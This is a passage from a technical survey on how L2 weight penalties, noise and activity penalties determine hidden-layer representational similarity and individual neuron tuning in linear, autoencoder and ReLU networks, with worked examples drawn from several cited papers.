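Minimum-weight-norm and minimum-representation-norm solutions each have a unique RSM, but the two usually differ. They match for one-hot inputs, because hidden activity then equals the incoming weights. More generally, they match up to an overall scale if the inputs are whitened, meaning that all input directions vary equally and independently, which is rarely true of real data.

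If the training inputs are linearly independent, the RSM of the minimum-representation-norm solutions is the matrix square root of the table of inner products between the targets. Unlike the minimum-weight-norm RSM, $X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X$, it does not depend on the inputs.

For example, let item A have the input (1, 0) and item B the input (1, 1), with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and the targets are orthogonal. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, the hidden representations are also orthogonal. In the minimum-weight-norm solutions, their cosine similarity is 0.41, so some of the similarity between the inputs remains in the hidden layer even though the task doesn't require it.

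The tree of categories showed the same pattern. With minimum representation norm, items closer together in the tree had more similar hidden representations. With minimum weight norm, the RSM reflected both the tree and accidental similarities between the random input vectors, and Braun and colleagues describe the tree structure as only weakly preserved.

This weakens the second premise of the argument for L2 penalties, that the selected representation reflects the task. The representation is task-specific, but some of the similarity in the hidden layer may come from how the inputs happened to be encoded, so a person who reads it as similarity in meaning could be wrong. A penalty on hidden activity would serve that person better than the usual penalty on weights.

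### What noise selects

Networks might end up with task-specific codes even without a penalty if such codes made them work better. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages and found that only one selects a task-specific code.

Selecting for better performance on new data does not fix the geometry, because error on new inputs depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. The two solutions to the two-item task give the same output for every input, so no test set could distinguish them.

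Resistance to input noise does not select a task-specific code either. Adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input number raises the expected squared error by $\sigma^2\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ per example, which is $17\sigma^2$ for both solutions. Minimising this increase leads to the least-squares region, where almost any RSM is possible.

Noise in the weights is different, because it acts on each layer separately. Noise in the incoming weights passes through the readout, so its effect grows with the size of the readout weights. Noise in the readout weights multiplies the hidden activity, so its effect grows with that activity. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the expected loss is

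$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c$ does not depend on which exact solution the network has. The minimum-representation-norm solutions, and no others, minimise this. In the two-item task with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight, the total squared error over both items rises by $20\sigma^2$ for the solution that costs 10 and by $30\sigma^2$ for the one that costs 15, plus a small term that is the same for both.

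Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) had already derived a penalty of this form in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, while studying noise as a training method. They add a small random perturbation to the weights before computing each gradient. In a two-layer linear network, this on average penalises hidden activity and readout weights, which amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the map applied to the training inputs. Noise can therefore fix the RSM without any L2 penalty.

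Braun and colleagues suggest that a need to tolerate noisy weights could help explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations. But the theorem does not directly support using an L2 penalty, because weight noise selects the minimum-representation-norm geometry, and an L2 penalty selects that geometry only when the inputs are whitened.

### Handwritten digits

To see whether the pattern extends beyond linear networks, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons from eight random starting points on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. After training, images of the same digit had similar hidden representations. The researchers then altered each network in four ways that left its outputs on the training images unchanged: rescaling neurons, adding nuisance neurons, duplicating neurons, or changing the weights along input directions that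 never occur in the training images, such as those from border pixels that are always black.

The results matched the linear theory. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Noise in the images hurt only the networks with altered weights for unobserved inputs, because it activated pixels that had always been black. Noise in the weights did not especially hurt those networks, but it hurt the other three kinds more than the originals. For example, noise makes a nuisance neuron's zero readout weight nonzero, so the neuron's activity affects the output. The noise hurt networks with duplicated neurons less because it partly averages out across the copies.

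These experiments show that extra freedom in the hidden layer hurts performance when the weights are noisy, but they do not test an L2 penalty. Braun and colleagues attribute the orderly codes of the original networks to small starting weights and mention no penalty in training. The digit network they reshaped into two elephants is also weaker evidence than the elephant in the linear network, because the linear network's output stayed exactly optimal.

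### Limits of the result

The RSM is unique only at the exact minimum, and the penalty does not resist small departures from it very strongly. In the two-item task, the cheapest solution in which the hidden representations of A and B have cosine similarity $\rho$ costs

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

A similarity of 0.14 raises the penalty by only 1%, and one of 0.42 raises it by 10%. At a similarity of 0.99, the penalty reaches about 71. A network that stops training with weights slightly larger than necessary could therefore show noticeable similarities that the task does not require.

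The theorem also covers the case where interpretability matters least. The product of a linear network's two matrices describes its whole function, so we don't need to examine the hidden layer to understand what the network does. The theorem is useful as a precise account of what an L2 penalty can and cannot remove.

Finally, the proof assumes two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. Most rotations of a ReLU layer change the output, so a ReLU network has a different set of exact solutions and needs a separate theorem.

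## Individual neurons: the rotation that remains and what removes it

In a two-layer linear network, an L2 penalty fixes how similar any two inputs' hidden representations are, but it does not fix what any single neuron responds to. For the two-item task, whose map is diag(4, 1), one of the cheapest solutions sets both weight matrices to diag(2, 1). The first neuron then responds only to item A and the second only to item B, so both are easy to label. To rotate this hidden layer by 45 degrees, multiply the incoming weights on the left by

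$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the readout weights on the right by its transpose, which reverses the rotation.

| Hidden layer | Item A | Item B | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 10 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (1.41, 1.41) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 10 |

The outputs and the RSM stay the same. The L2 penalty does too, because a rotation does not change the length of the vector formed by each item's incoming weights. But the labels no longer describe the neurons, because both neurons respond equally to item A and differ only in the sign of their response to item B.

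Every angle of rotation does equally well under an equal L2 penalty, so the penalty cannot give single neurons a meaning. The angle a network reaches depends on its starting weights, and also on the optimiser if its weight decay favours some angles. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, all in use, an invertible map has a million adjustable entries and a rotation has 499,500 independent angles. By that count, the penalty removes only about half of the freedom to transform the layer.

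### Linear autoencoders

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, usually through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than the input has numbers. A linear autoencoder with $k$ hidden neurons does this best by keeping the data's components along the top $k$ principal directions, the mutually orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. Without a penalty, the hidden layer can hold any invertible mixture of these components.

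Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that an L2 penalty on both layers reduces this freedom to rotations and reflections. Their work began with a theorem Plaut stated in 2018, that the principal directions could be recovered from a trained linear autoencoder's readout weights. Experiments seemed to confirm it, even though the freedom to insert any invertible map should have made the recovery impossible. Plaut's code included an L2 penalty that the theorem had left out.

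With the penalty, the two weight matrices are transposes of each other wherever the gradient is zero. At the minimum,

$$W_2=U\left(I-\lambda\Sigma^{-2}\right)^{1/2}O^{\top},\qquad W_1=W_2^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the top principal directions, $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the data, and $O$ is any orthogonal matrix. The formula applies when every $\sigma_i^2$ is larger than $\lambda$, and the network drops any direction where $\sigma_i^2 \le \lambda$. If $\sigma_i^2=4$ and $\lambda=1$, the network reproduces 75% of the component along direction $i$.

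A penalty on the squared entries of the product $W_2W_1$ leaves all the invertible maps available, as Kunin and colleagues also showed.

If the $\sigma_i$ all differ, the singular value decomposition of $W_2$ returns $U$ whatever $O$ is. This standard calculation therefore recovers the principal directions, even though no single neuron represents any of them. The remaining rotation is less of a problem for someone willing to study directions in the hidden layer instead of neurons, though those directions may not mean anything to a person.

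### Unequal penalties

A simple way to break the symmetry is to penalise some neurons more than others. Suppose the penalty strength is 0.1 for the first neuron's weights and 0.2 for the second's. In the two-item task, the cost per layer is then:

| Hidden layer | Squared weights per layer, neurons 1 and 2 | Cost per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 1 | 0.6 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.75 |
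| Neurons swapped | 1 and 4 | 0.9 |

At an angle $\theta$, the total penalty is $0.75-0.15\cos2\theta$, which is lowest when the more lightly penalized neuron carries the stronger channel. No other exact solution has a lower penalty. Every exact solution has a penalty of at least 0.5, which is 0.1 times the nuclear norm, plus 0.1 times the size of the second neuron's contribution to the map. That contribution has a size of at least 1, because a single neuron cannot get closer than that to diag(4, 1).

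Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) proved the general result for linear autoencoders in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*. If the penalties increase from neuron to neuron and the largest is smaller than the variance of the weakest component kept, then at the minimum each neuron holds one principal component. The components appear in order of variance, and only their signs are undetermined. There are no other local minima where training could get stuck.

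The "eventually" in the title refers to how long this takes. Gradient descent quickly finds the right set of directions, and the reconstruction error falls. It then has to turn the hidden layer to the right angle, and the loss hardly changes along the way. Bao and colleagues measured the difficulty by the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature at the minimum to the shallowest. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so the number of steps needed along the shallowest grows roughly in proportion to this ratio. With $k$ neurons and component variances $v_1>\dots>v_k$, the condition number is at least

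$$2(k-1)\left(\frac{1}{v_k}-\frac{1}{v_1}\right)\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}(v_i-v_k).$$

For two neurons, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative. If the variances are $k, k-1, \dots, 1$, the bound is about 2.7 for three neurons, 583 for ten and 950,000 for a hundred. These figures assume the best choice of penalties, which requires knowing the variances in advance.

The slow stage also barely changes the training and validation loss, so someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off could easily have a network whose neurons were still mixed. Bao and colleagues found the same problem with a version of nested dropout, a method that switches off all the neurons after a randomly chosen one. They got much faster results by adding a term to each update that rotates the hidden layer directly. But that update is not the gradient of any loss, so no penalty could reproduce it.

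### Activity that cannot go below zero

After the 45-degree rotation, the first neuron's activity for item B is −0.71, which a ReLU neuron cannot produce. If activity must be nonnegative, the code (2, 0), (0, 1) cannot be rotated, and the only other two-neuron code with the same RSM swaps the neurons. With more neurons, the inner product of two nonnegative representations is still a sum of nonnegative terms, so a zero in the RSM means that no individual neuron is active for both inputs.

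Biases can get around this. If the first neuron has a bias of 0.71, the rotated code becomes (2.12, 1.41) for A and (0, 0.71) for B, and a bias on the output cancels the change. The squared weights still sum to 10, so nonnegativity and an L2 penalty that excludes biases do not together determine what the neurons respond to. They don't even determine the RSM, since the inner product between A and B is now 1. But the total squared activity has risen from 5 to 7, so a penalty on activity would favour the original code.

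Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) built a theory on this effect in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. Their constraints come from biology, where firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy. They studied networks that represent several factors, such as an object's size and brightness, and asked when each neuron would depend on at most one factor. Such a code is called modular, and any other code is mixed.

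In their simplest theorem, the factors are independent, have mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$, and range from $-a$ to $a$. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a bias. If neuron $j$ gives factor $k$ the weight $M_{jk}$, its bias must be at least $a\sum_k|M_{jk}|$ to keep the activity nonnegative when every factor takes its worst value at once. With the smallest biases allowed, the average squared activity is

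$$(\sigma^2+a^2)\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}^2+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}| .$$

The theorem fixes the total variance of the hidden activity, and therefore the first term. The second term is zero only if every neuron depends on a single factor, so the codes with the lowest average squared activity are exactly the modular ones. For example, suppose two factors are uniform between −1 and 1. If two neurons each follow a different factor, their average squared activities sum to 2.67. If they instead compute $0.8e_1-0.6e_2$ and $0.6e_1+0.8e_2$, each needs a bias of 1.4 rather than 1, and the sum rises to 4.59.

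The theorem does not limit the number of neurons per factor, because replacing a neuron with suitably scaled copies again does not increase the penalty.

Whittington and colleagues extended the result to networks that receive mixtures of the factors and have to reconstruct them. They trained linear networks with one hidden layer on six independent factors. The neurons became modular when training included nonnegativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, but stayed mixed if any of the three was missing. The L2 weight penalty was therefore necessary in these networks but not sufficient.

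### A counterexample with ReLU neurons

The published version of the reconstruction theorem contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. It did not assume that the hidden activity is a linear function of the factors, and without that assumption it is false. The corrected paper gives a counterexample with two independent factors, each uniform between −1 and 1. Rotate the pair of factors by any angle to get two numbers $u$ and $v$, and use four neurons:

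$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-u),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(v),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-v).$$

Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $u$, and the other two give $v$ in the same way, so a linear readout can reconstruct both factors. No neuron needs a bias. The average squared activity is 2/3, the lowest possible for a nonnegative code with this readout penalty and half that of the best linear code with the same penalty.

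The squared activity is the average of $u^2+v^2$, which a rotation does not change. The codes with the least squared activity therefore include one in which every neuron responds to a single factor and infinitely many in which every neuron responds to both. These codes also have different RSMs. For example, the representations of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an inner product of 0 in the unrotated code and 0.5 after a 45-degree rotation. A layer of ReLU neurons can compute any of these codes, and the L2 penalty on its incoming weights is the same at every angle. In this example, combining nonnegative activity, an activity penalty and an L2 weight penalty does not ensure that each neuron responds to a single factor.

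Whittington and colleagues got modular neurons in deep ReLU networks, including one with five hidden layers. When they made the inputs a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers became modular. They acknowledge that the theorems do not cover such networks and that they have only experimental evidence for this result.

### Range rather than independence

Real factors are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that modularity doesn't require independence, at least for linear codes. It depends mostly on which extreme values of the factors occur together.

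Any difference in squared activity again comes from the biases, because rotating a linear code does not change the total variance of its activity. Suppose two neurons each follow one factor and need biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. A neuron that adds up their inputs needs a bias of $b_1+b_2$ if both factors can be at their lowest at the same time, and $(b_1+b_2)^2$ is more than $b_1^2+b_2^2$. If the two lows never coincide, the mixed neuron can have a smaller bias, which may make the squared activity lower.

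The table shows the effect in three small datasets, each with two mean-zero factors. It compares the average squared activity of a modular code with that of the same code rotated by 45 degrees.

| Combinations of the two factors | Modular code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but the factors are equal 80% of the time | 4 | 6 |
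| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

The factors in the second dataset have a correlation of 0.6, but the data include all four corners of their range, and the modular code still has the lower penalty. Mixing has the lower penalty in the third dataset, where the factors are uncorrelated but the data include none of the corners.

Dorrell and colleagues found the exact condition for a linear autoencoder that receives the factors directly. Subtract each factor's mean, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value $m_j$ is no further from zero than its highest. For two factors with covariance $c$, define

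$$F=\begin{pmatrix}m_1^2&-c\\-c&m_2^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad E=\{y: y^{\top}F^{-1}y=1\}.$$

$E$ is usually an ellipse. The code with the lowest penalty is modular if and only if $E$ lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In the first dataset, the hull is a square and $E$ is a circle that just fits inside it. In the third, $E$ is the same circle, but the hull is a diamond and the circle extends beyond it.

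This condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. The weight penalty stops the network from shrinking its activity toward zero and compensating with huge readout weights, but the activity penalty determines whether the neurons mix.

In a simulation, removing a single data point turned a modular code into a mixed one. The researchers also trained a ReLU network to report which of nine regions of an image contained the one lit pixel and where the pixel was within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, separate neurons represented the two answers. Removing the corner combinations of region and position from the training data mixed the two representations, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not. Autoencoders, including one trained on realistic images, showed the same pattern.

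Recordings from rodent brains also fit the theory. Grid cells, which represent an animal's position, shifted toward rewards in an experiment where rewards appeared only in certain places, but kept a purely spatial code in one where any combination of position and reward was possible. Both results were known before the theory, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

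The theory also implies that a neuron that appears to mix several variables may represent a single variable that nobody measured. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that keeps track of three objects whose positions are correlated. Each neuron represented one object. But to a researcher who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would appear to mix those two.

Because the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, even an extremely rare data point can determine the outcome. With some reconstruction error allowed, the optimal code did not depend on very rare points.

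### Factors that overlap in the input

Networks usually receive inputs in which the factors are already mixed, such as the pixels of an image. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to inputs of the form $x=As$, where $s$ contains the factors and $A$ is any matrix with linearly independent columns. The network is still a linear autoencoder with biases, nonnegative activity, and penalties on activity and on both layers of weights.

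Their method searches over RSMs instead of weights. For a large family of networks, this makes the problem convex, so any RSM that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall. A convex problem can still have several equally good solutions, as with the rotated ReLU codes. The method generally needs more neurons than data points, so a network trained on a million images would need over a million hidden neurons. Most of the family also requires an affine readout (a weighted sum plus a constant), which fits the last hidden layer of a deep network better than the earlier ones.

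For the autoencoder, the researchers could drop the first requirement, and the result holds as long as there are more neurons than factors. They call the condition "tight scattering". Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the factors and $G=A^{\top}A$ the table of inner products between the columns of $A$. The weight penalty has strength $\lambda$ relative to the activity penalty. Define a diagonal matrix $D$ and a matrix $F$ by

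$$D_{jj}^2=\frac{\Sigma_{jj}+m_j^2+\lambda(G^{-1})_{jj}}{\lambda G_{jj}},\qquad F=\lambda DGD-\lambda G^{-1}-\Sigma .$$

The factors are tightly scattered if the convex hull of the data encloses the ellipse $E$ for this $F$ and touches $E$ only where $E$ extends furthest along one of the factors' axes. The optimal code is modular if and only if the factors are tightly scattered. According to Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, earlier results on related problems gave necessary or sufficient conditions, but never both.

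The strength of the weight penalty now matters. Take two independent factors that are each 1 or −1, and suppose that the columns of $A$ have length 1 and inner product $\rho$. The diagonal entries of $F$ are 1, and the off-diagonal entries are

$$f=2\rho\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho^2}\right).$$

The ellipse fits inside the square of data points when $f$ is between −1 and 1. If $\rho=0$, the code is always modular. If $\rho=0.3$, it is modular only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.61, and if $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, it is always mixed. A stronger L2 penalty can therefore turn readable neurons into mixed ones. This happens because the minimum-weight-norm geometry keeps some of the similarity between the factors' input patterns, which neurons that each follow a single independent factor cannot represent.

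The researchers saw this in simulations that allowed some reconstruction error, where a lightly penalised network was modular and a more heavily penalised one was not. Overlap can also make a code modular. In one of their datasets, the code with the lowest penalty was mixed when the factors' input patterns were orthogonal and modular when the patterns overlapped by a particular amount.

Checking for tight scattering requires knowing the true factors, and someone trying to interpret a network usually doesn't know them.

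### When the RSM determines the neurons

A related theorem in the same paper does not mention factors. It starts from a nonnegative code and asks whether any other nonnegative code has the same RSM. If the only alternatives reorder the neurons, every optimal network with that RSM contains the same set of tuning curves. (A neuron's tuning curve describes how its activity depends on the input.)

The code (2, 0), (0, 1) passes this test, but many codes fail it. For example, if two items have the representations (2, 1) and (1, 2), a rotation of about 27 degrees turns them into (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). No activation is negative, and the RSM is unchanged. But the second neuron, which responded to both items before the rotation, now responds to only one, so a person would describe it differently.

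Dorrell, Latham and Whittington proved that the neurons are unique if their responses are "different enough". Their condition uses all the ellipses that are centred on the neurons' average activities and defined by a positive definite matrix $F$ whose diagonal entries are the squares of those averages. Each ellipse just touches the boundary where a neuron's activity reaches zero. If the convex hull of the responses encloses at least one of these ellipses, and touches it only along the neurons' axes, then any rotation that mixes neurons would push some activity below zero.

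They illustrate this with place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Two cells with well-separated locations met the condition. When the researchers moved the locations close enough to overlap, the condition failed, and they found a rotation that gave two different tuning curves with the same RSM.

The condition is sufficient, and the researchers conjecture that it is also necessary. Taken literally, the conjecture is false for very small datasets. For example, the code (2, 0), (0, 1) is unique up to a swap, but the line segment between its two points cannot enclose an ellipse.

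Unlike tight scattering for factors, this condition depends only on activity that researchers can record. But checking conditions of this kind is often NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for all large problems. The theorem also assumes a fixed RSM, so it does not help when codes with different RSMs are equally optimal.

### One neuron or two for a single variable

Even with only one variable to represent, the cheapest code may use two kinds of neuron. In the retina, ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington worked out when such a split saves energy. The hidden activity can be any nonnegative function of a variable $I\ge0$, an affine readout has to recover $I$ exactly, and the cost combines squared activity with squared readout weights. A single ON channel is cheapest when

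$$P(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages.

Suppose $I$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Both averages equal $p$, so the condition becomes $1-p>p$, and a single ON channel has the lowest total penalty when $I$ is 0 more than half the time. With $p=0.2$ and a readout penalty of strength $\lambda$, the total penalty is $0.89\sqrt\lambda$ for an ON neuron and $1.79\sqrt\lambda$ for an OFF neuron. If $I$ is 0 less than half the time, the lowest-penalty code is a single OFF channel, active only when $I$ is 0. For a variable with two values, a split never has a strictly lower total penalty than the better single channel.

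A variable with more values can have both ON and OFF neurons. If $I$ is uniform between 0 and 1, zero almost never occurs, the right-hand side is 0.75, and the optimal code has both kinds. Adding zeros to the data shrinks the range of the OFF neurons, and they disappear once zeros make up more than 3/7 of the data, or about 43%. Whether a network represents a property with one kind of neuron or both can therefore depend on how often the property is absent from the data, even if the task is the same.

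## One hidden layer of ReLU neurons

An L2 penalty leaves a linear hidden layer free to rotate, but rotating a layer of ReLU neurons usually changes the output. The remaining symmetries act on single neurons or groups of neurons, and the penalty's effect on them is fairly easy to calculate.

### What a neuron costs

Let $p$ be the length of the vector that holds a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and let $r$ be the length of the vector of its readout weights. The neuron adds $p^2+r^2$ to the sum of squares. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing the readout weights by $\alpha$ leaves the output alone and changes the cost to

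$$\alpha^2p^2+\frac{r^2}{\alpha^2}=\left(\alpha p-\frac{r}{\alpha}\right)^2+2pr .$$

The lowest possible penalty is $2pr$, reached when the two lengths are equal. For example, a neuron with lengths 3 and 1 has a penalty of 10. The rescaling that minimizes the penalty makes both lengths √3 and lowers it to 6. The neuron's contribution to the RSM is proportional to $p^2$, which falls from 9 to 3.

We call $pr$ the neuron's strength. When every neuron is scaled to minimize the penalty, an L2 penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) traces this equivalence to work from 1998.

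A penalty on strength, rather than on squared strength, can remove neurons completely. As we raise a new neuron's strength from zero, the error falls at some rate $g$ and the penalty rises at rate $\lambda$. If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the neuron's strength stays at zero. A penalty on squared strength has no slope at zero, so it would keep every neuron that reduces the error even slightly. Statisticians use the same effect in the lasso, a method for selecting a few variables out of many. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) shows that training with an L2 penalty is a version of the group lasso, in which all of a neuron's weights go to zero together.

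The penalty also merges neurons. Suppose two neurons are active on exactly the same training examples, and both are scaled so that their readout weights are 1. If their incoming vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 4), their strengths add up to 7. A single neuron with the incoming vector (3, 4) has a strength of 5 and gives the same output as the pair on every training example, though its output may differ on other inputs.

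### Essential and auxiliary neurons

A ReLU neuron switches on or off at a boundary in the space of inputs, which is a point if there is one input number and a line if there are two. The network's output can bend only along these boundaries, which we will call creases. Several neurons can share a crease, even if they are active on opposite sides of it, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ switch at the same place.

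For each crease $q$, let $\beta_q$ be the sum, over all the neurons there, of each neuron's readout weights times the length of its incoming vector. This sum measures how sharply the output bends at the crease. If it is zero, the neurons there cancel out or have no influence, and the function has no bend. Theiss and colleagues proved that their symmetries connect two ReLU networks exactly when the networks have the same $\beta_q$ at every crease and the same leftover linear part. Their list of symmetries is therefore complete for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, because the function determines every $\beta_q$ and the linear part. They do not claim that the list is complete in general, and deeper networks have other symmetries that span several layers.

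Some of these symmetries look complicated. For example, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, a neuron can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ if other neurons make up the linear difference. Theiss and colleagues showed that every symmetry on their list affects the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or scaling neurons' responses, or by undoing one of these changes.

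The RSM therefore splits into two sums. The essential sum comes from creases where the function bends, and every equivalent network must have at least one neuron at each of these creases. The auxiliary sum comes from all the other neurons. Rescaling can give each term in either sum any positive weight.

In the network for $|x|$ with the nuisance neuron ReLU(x + 3), the inputs −1 and 1 had a cosine similarity of 0.87. That similarity is entirely auxiliary, because the two essential neurons never respond to the same input. Making the nuisance neuron's incoming weight and bias ten times larger multiplies the auxiliary part of the dot product by 100. This raises the cosine similarity to 0.998, while the network still computes $|x|$.

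### How the freedom grows with width

Theiss and colleagues measured how well a network matches a reference, such as a brain recording, by correlating the off-diagonal entries of their representational similarity matrices. They proved that the range of correlations possible for networks that compute the same function grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the inputs and the reference, but not on the function.

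The extreme case described earlier, where the correlation can approach 1 or −1 for any reference, arises whenever the inputs are affinely independent. This means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, which is typical of a small set of images with many pixels. With 10 inputs, 44 extra neurons are enough. The proof uses neurons with readout weights of zero that respond equally to two inputs and to no others, so each neuron raises a single off-diagonal entry of the RSM. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, but the pair with the lowest target needs no neuron because adding a constant to all the entries doesn't change the correlation. The original neurons can keep their function while their activity shrinks almost to zero, as long as their readout weights grow to compensate.

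Other sets of inputs impose some limits. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can have a positive correlation with a reference in which −1 and 1 are similar to each other but 0 is orthogonal to both. A neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its activity is the average of its activities at −1 and 1.

Some researchers expect networks trained on harder tasks to be more alike, because harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that a larger network can have as many spare neurons on a hard task as a smaller one has on an easy task.

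### The smallest weights for a fixed function

Minimising the weights removes the auxiliary part. The strengths of the neurons at a crease cannot add up to less than the length of $\beta_q$, so every network that computes the function has a sum of squared weights and biases of at least

$$2\sum_q\lVert\beta_q\rVert .$$

Theiss and colleagues proved that the RSM of any network that reaches this bound has the form

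$$\sum_q\lVert\beta_q\rVert\left(t_q\,F_q^{+}+(1-t_q)\,F_q^{-}\right).$$

$F_q^{+}$ and $F_q^{-}$ are the RSM contributions of two neurons at crease $q$ that have unit-length incoming vectors and face opposite ways. The number $t_q$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the crease's strength that faces the same way as the first neuron.

This RSM is unique only if two conditions hold. First, the neurons at the essential creases must produce the function's leftover linear part by themselves, with some choice of shares and no more neurons than the layer has. Second, only one choice of shares may work, which is guaranteed if the matrices $\beta_q\bar w_q^{\top}$ are linearly independent, where $\bar w_q$ is the unit incoming vector for crease $q$. When both conditions hold, all minimum-weight-norm solutions have the same RSM, and adding neurons to the layer doesn't change it.

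The function $|x|$ has one crease, at zero, with $\beta=2$. The bound is 4, and the only possible share is one half. This gives the RSM of the original two-neuron network, whose squared weights sum to 4, equal to the bound.

When the theorem applies, it supports the second premise of the argument for L2 penalties, that the selected representation reflects the task. Each crease contributes to the RSM in proportion to how sharply the function bends there. The theorem also constrains individual neurons more than its linear counterpart does, since every active neuron has to lie on one of the function's creases.

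### When the conditions fail

The "tent" function is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1 and rises to a peak of 1 in the middle. Three ReLU neurons can compute it in two ways:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

or

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

All the neurons face right in the first network and left in the second. Theiss and colleagues use this example to show that minimising the weights may not determine the RSM. At the best scale, both networks have a sum of squares of about 9.66, the lowest possible. Both output zero for the input 2, but the squared hidden activity for that input is about 15.1 in the first network and zero in the second. Someone who inspected the first network might conclude that it represents large positive inputs in detail, but the second does not represent them at all. A network with six neurons can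 also mix the two solutions in any proportion, which gives infinitely many RSMs.

The other condition fails when a ReLU network has to copy two numbers. The copying function has no bends, so it has no essential creases, and neurons at essential creases cannot produce its linear part. This is why the earlier counterexample with the neurons ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) has no unique RSM. Its sum of squared weights is 8 at every angle of rotation, which is the minimum for any network that copies both numbers.

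Penalising hidden activity and readout weights, instead of all the weights, gives a similar theorem. This penalty favours neurons facing the direction that produces less activity on the inputs, which can break some ties. But the penalty may have no minimum. For example, if the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2) is inactive on all of them. Its incoming weight and bias can grow without limit while its readout weight shrinks toward zero, so the penalty keeps falling.

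### Copies cost nothing

The L2 penalty does not limit how many neurons the network uses, as the duplicated neuron in the network for $|x|$ showed. A layer of 1,000 neurons could compute $|x|$ with two active neurons or with all 1,000, and the L2 penalty and the RSM would be the same.

The larger network would have more neurons to check, though each would be a scaled copy of one of two neurons. The copies could still mislead someone who counts neurons to judge how much of a network is used for something, or who switches off one neuron to see whether it matters. A penalty on strength raised to a power below 1 would discourage copies, because two half-strength neurons would incur a larger penalty than one at full strength. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies penalties of this kind.

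### XOR and the choice of function

The theorem by Theiss and colleagues compares networks that compute the same function on every possible input. Training data specify the output for only some inputs, so an L2 penalty also has to select among different functions that fit the data, and these can have different representations.

An experiment by Theiss and colleagues illustrates the problem. They trained 1,000 networks on XOR, using inputs of −1 or 1, and 296 solved the task almost perfectly. Among these solutions they found two families, each containing three groups. In one family, the output depends only on the difference between the two inputs, and in the other, only on their sum. Each group has a representative solution that meets the theorem's conditions, so the function it computes has a unique minimum-weight-norm RSM. But the six functions are all different, and the theorem does not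 compare them.

We can compare them by calculating their penalties. The representative solutions all give the four inputs scores of 0.71 or −0.71, and the sign of the score is the answer. Leaving out the bias on the output, four of the functions need a sum of squares of at least 7.46. The other two need only 4:

$$\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}-0.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.71-\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}.$$

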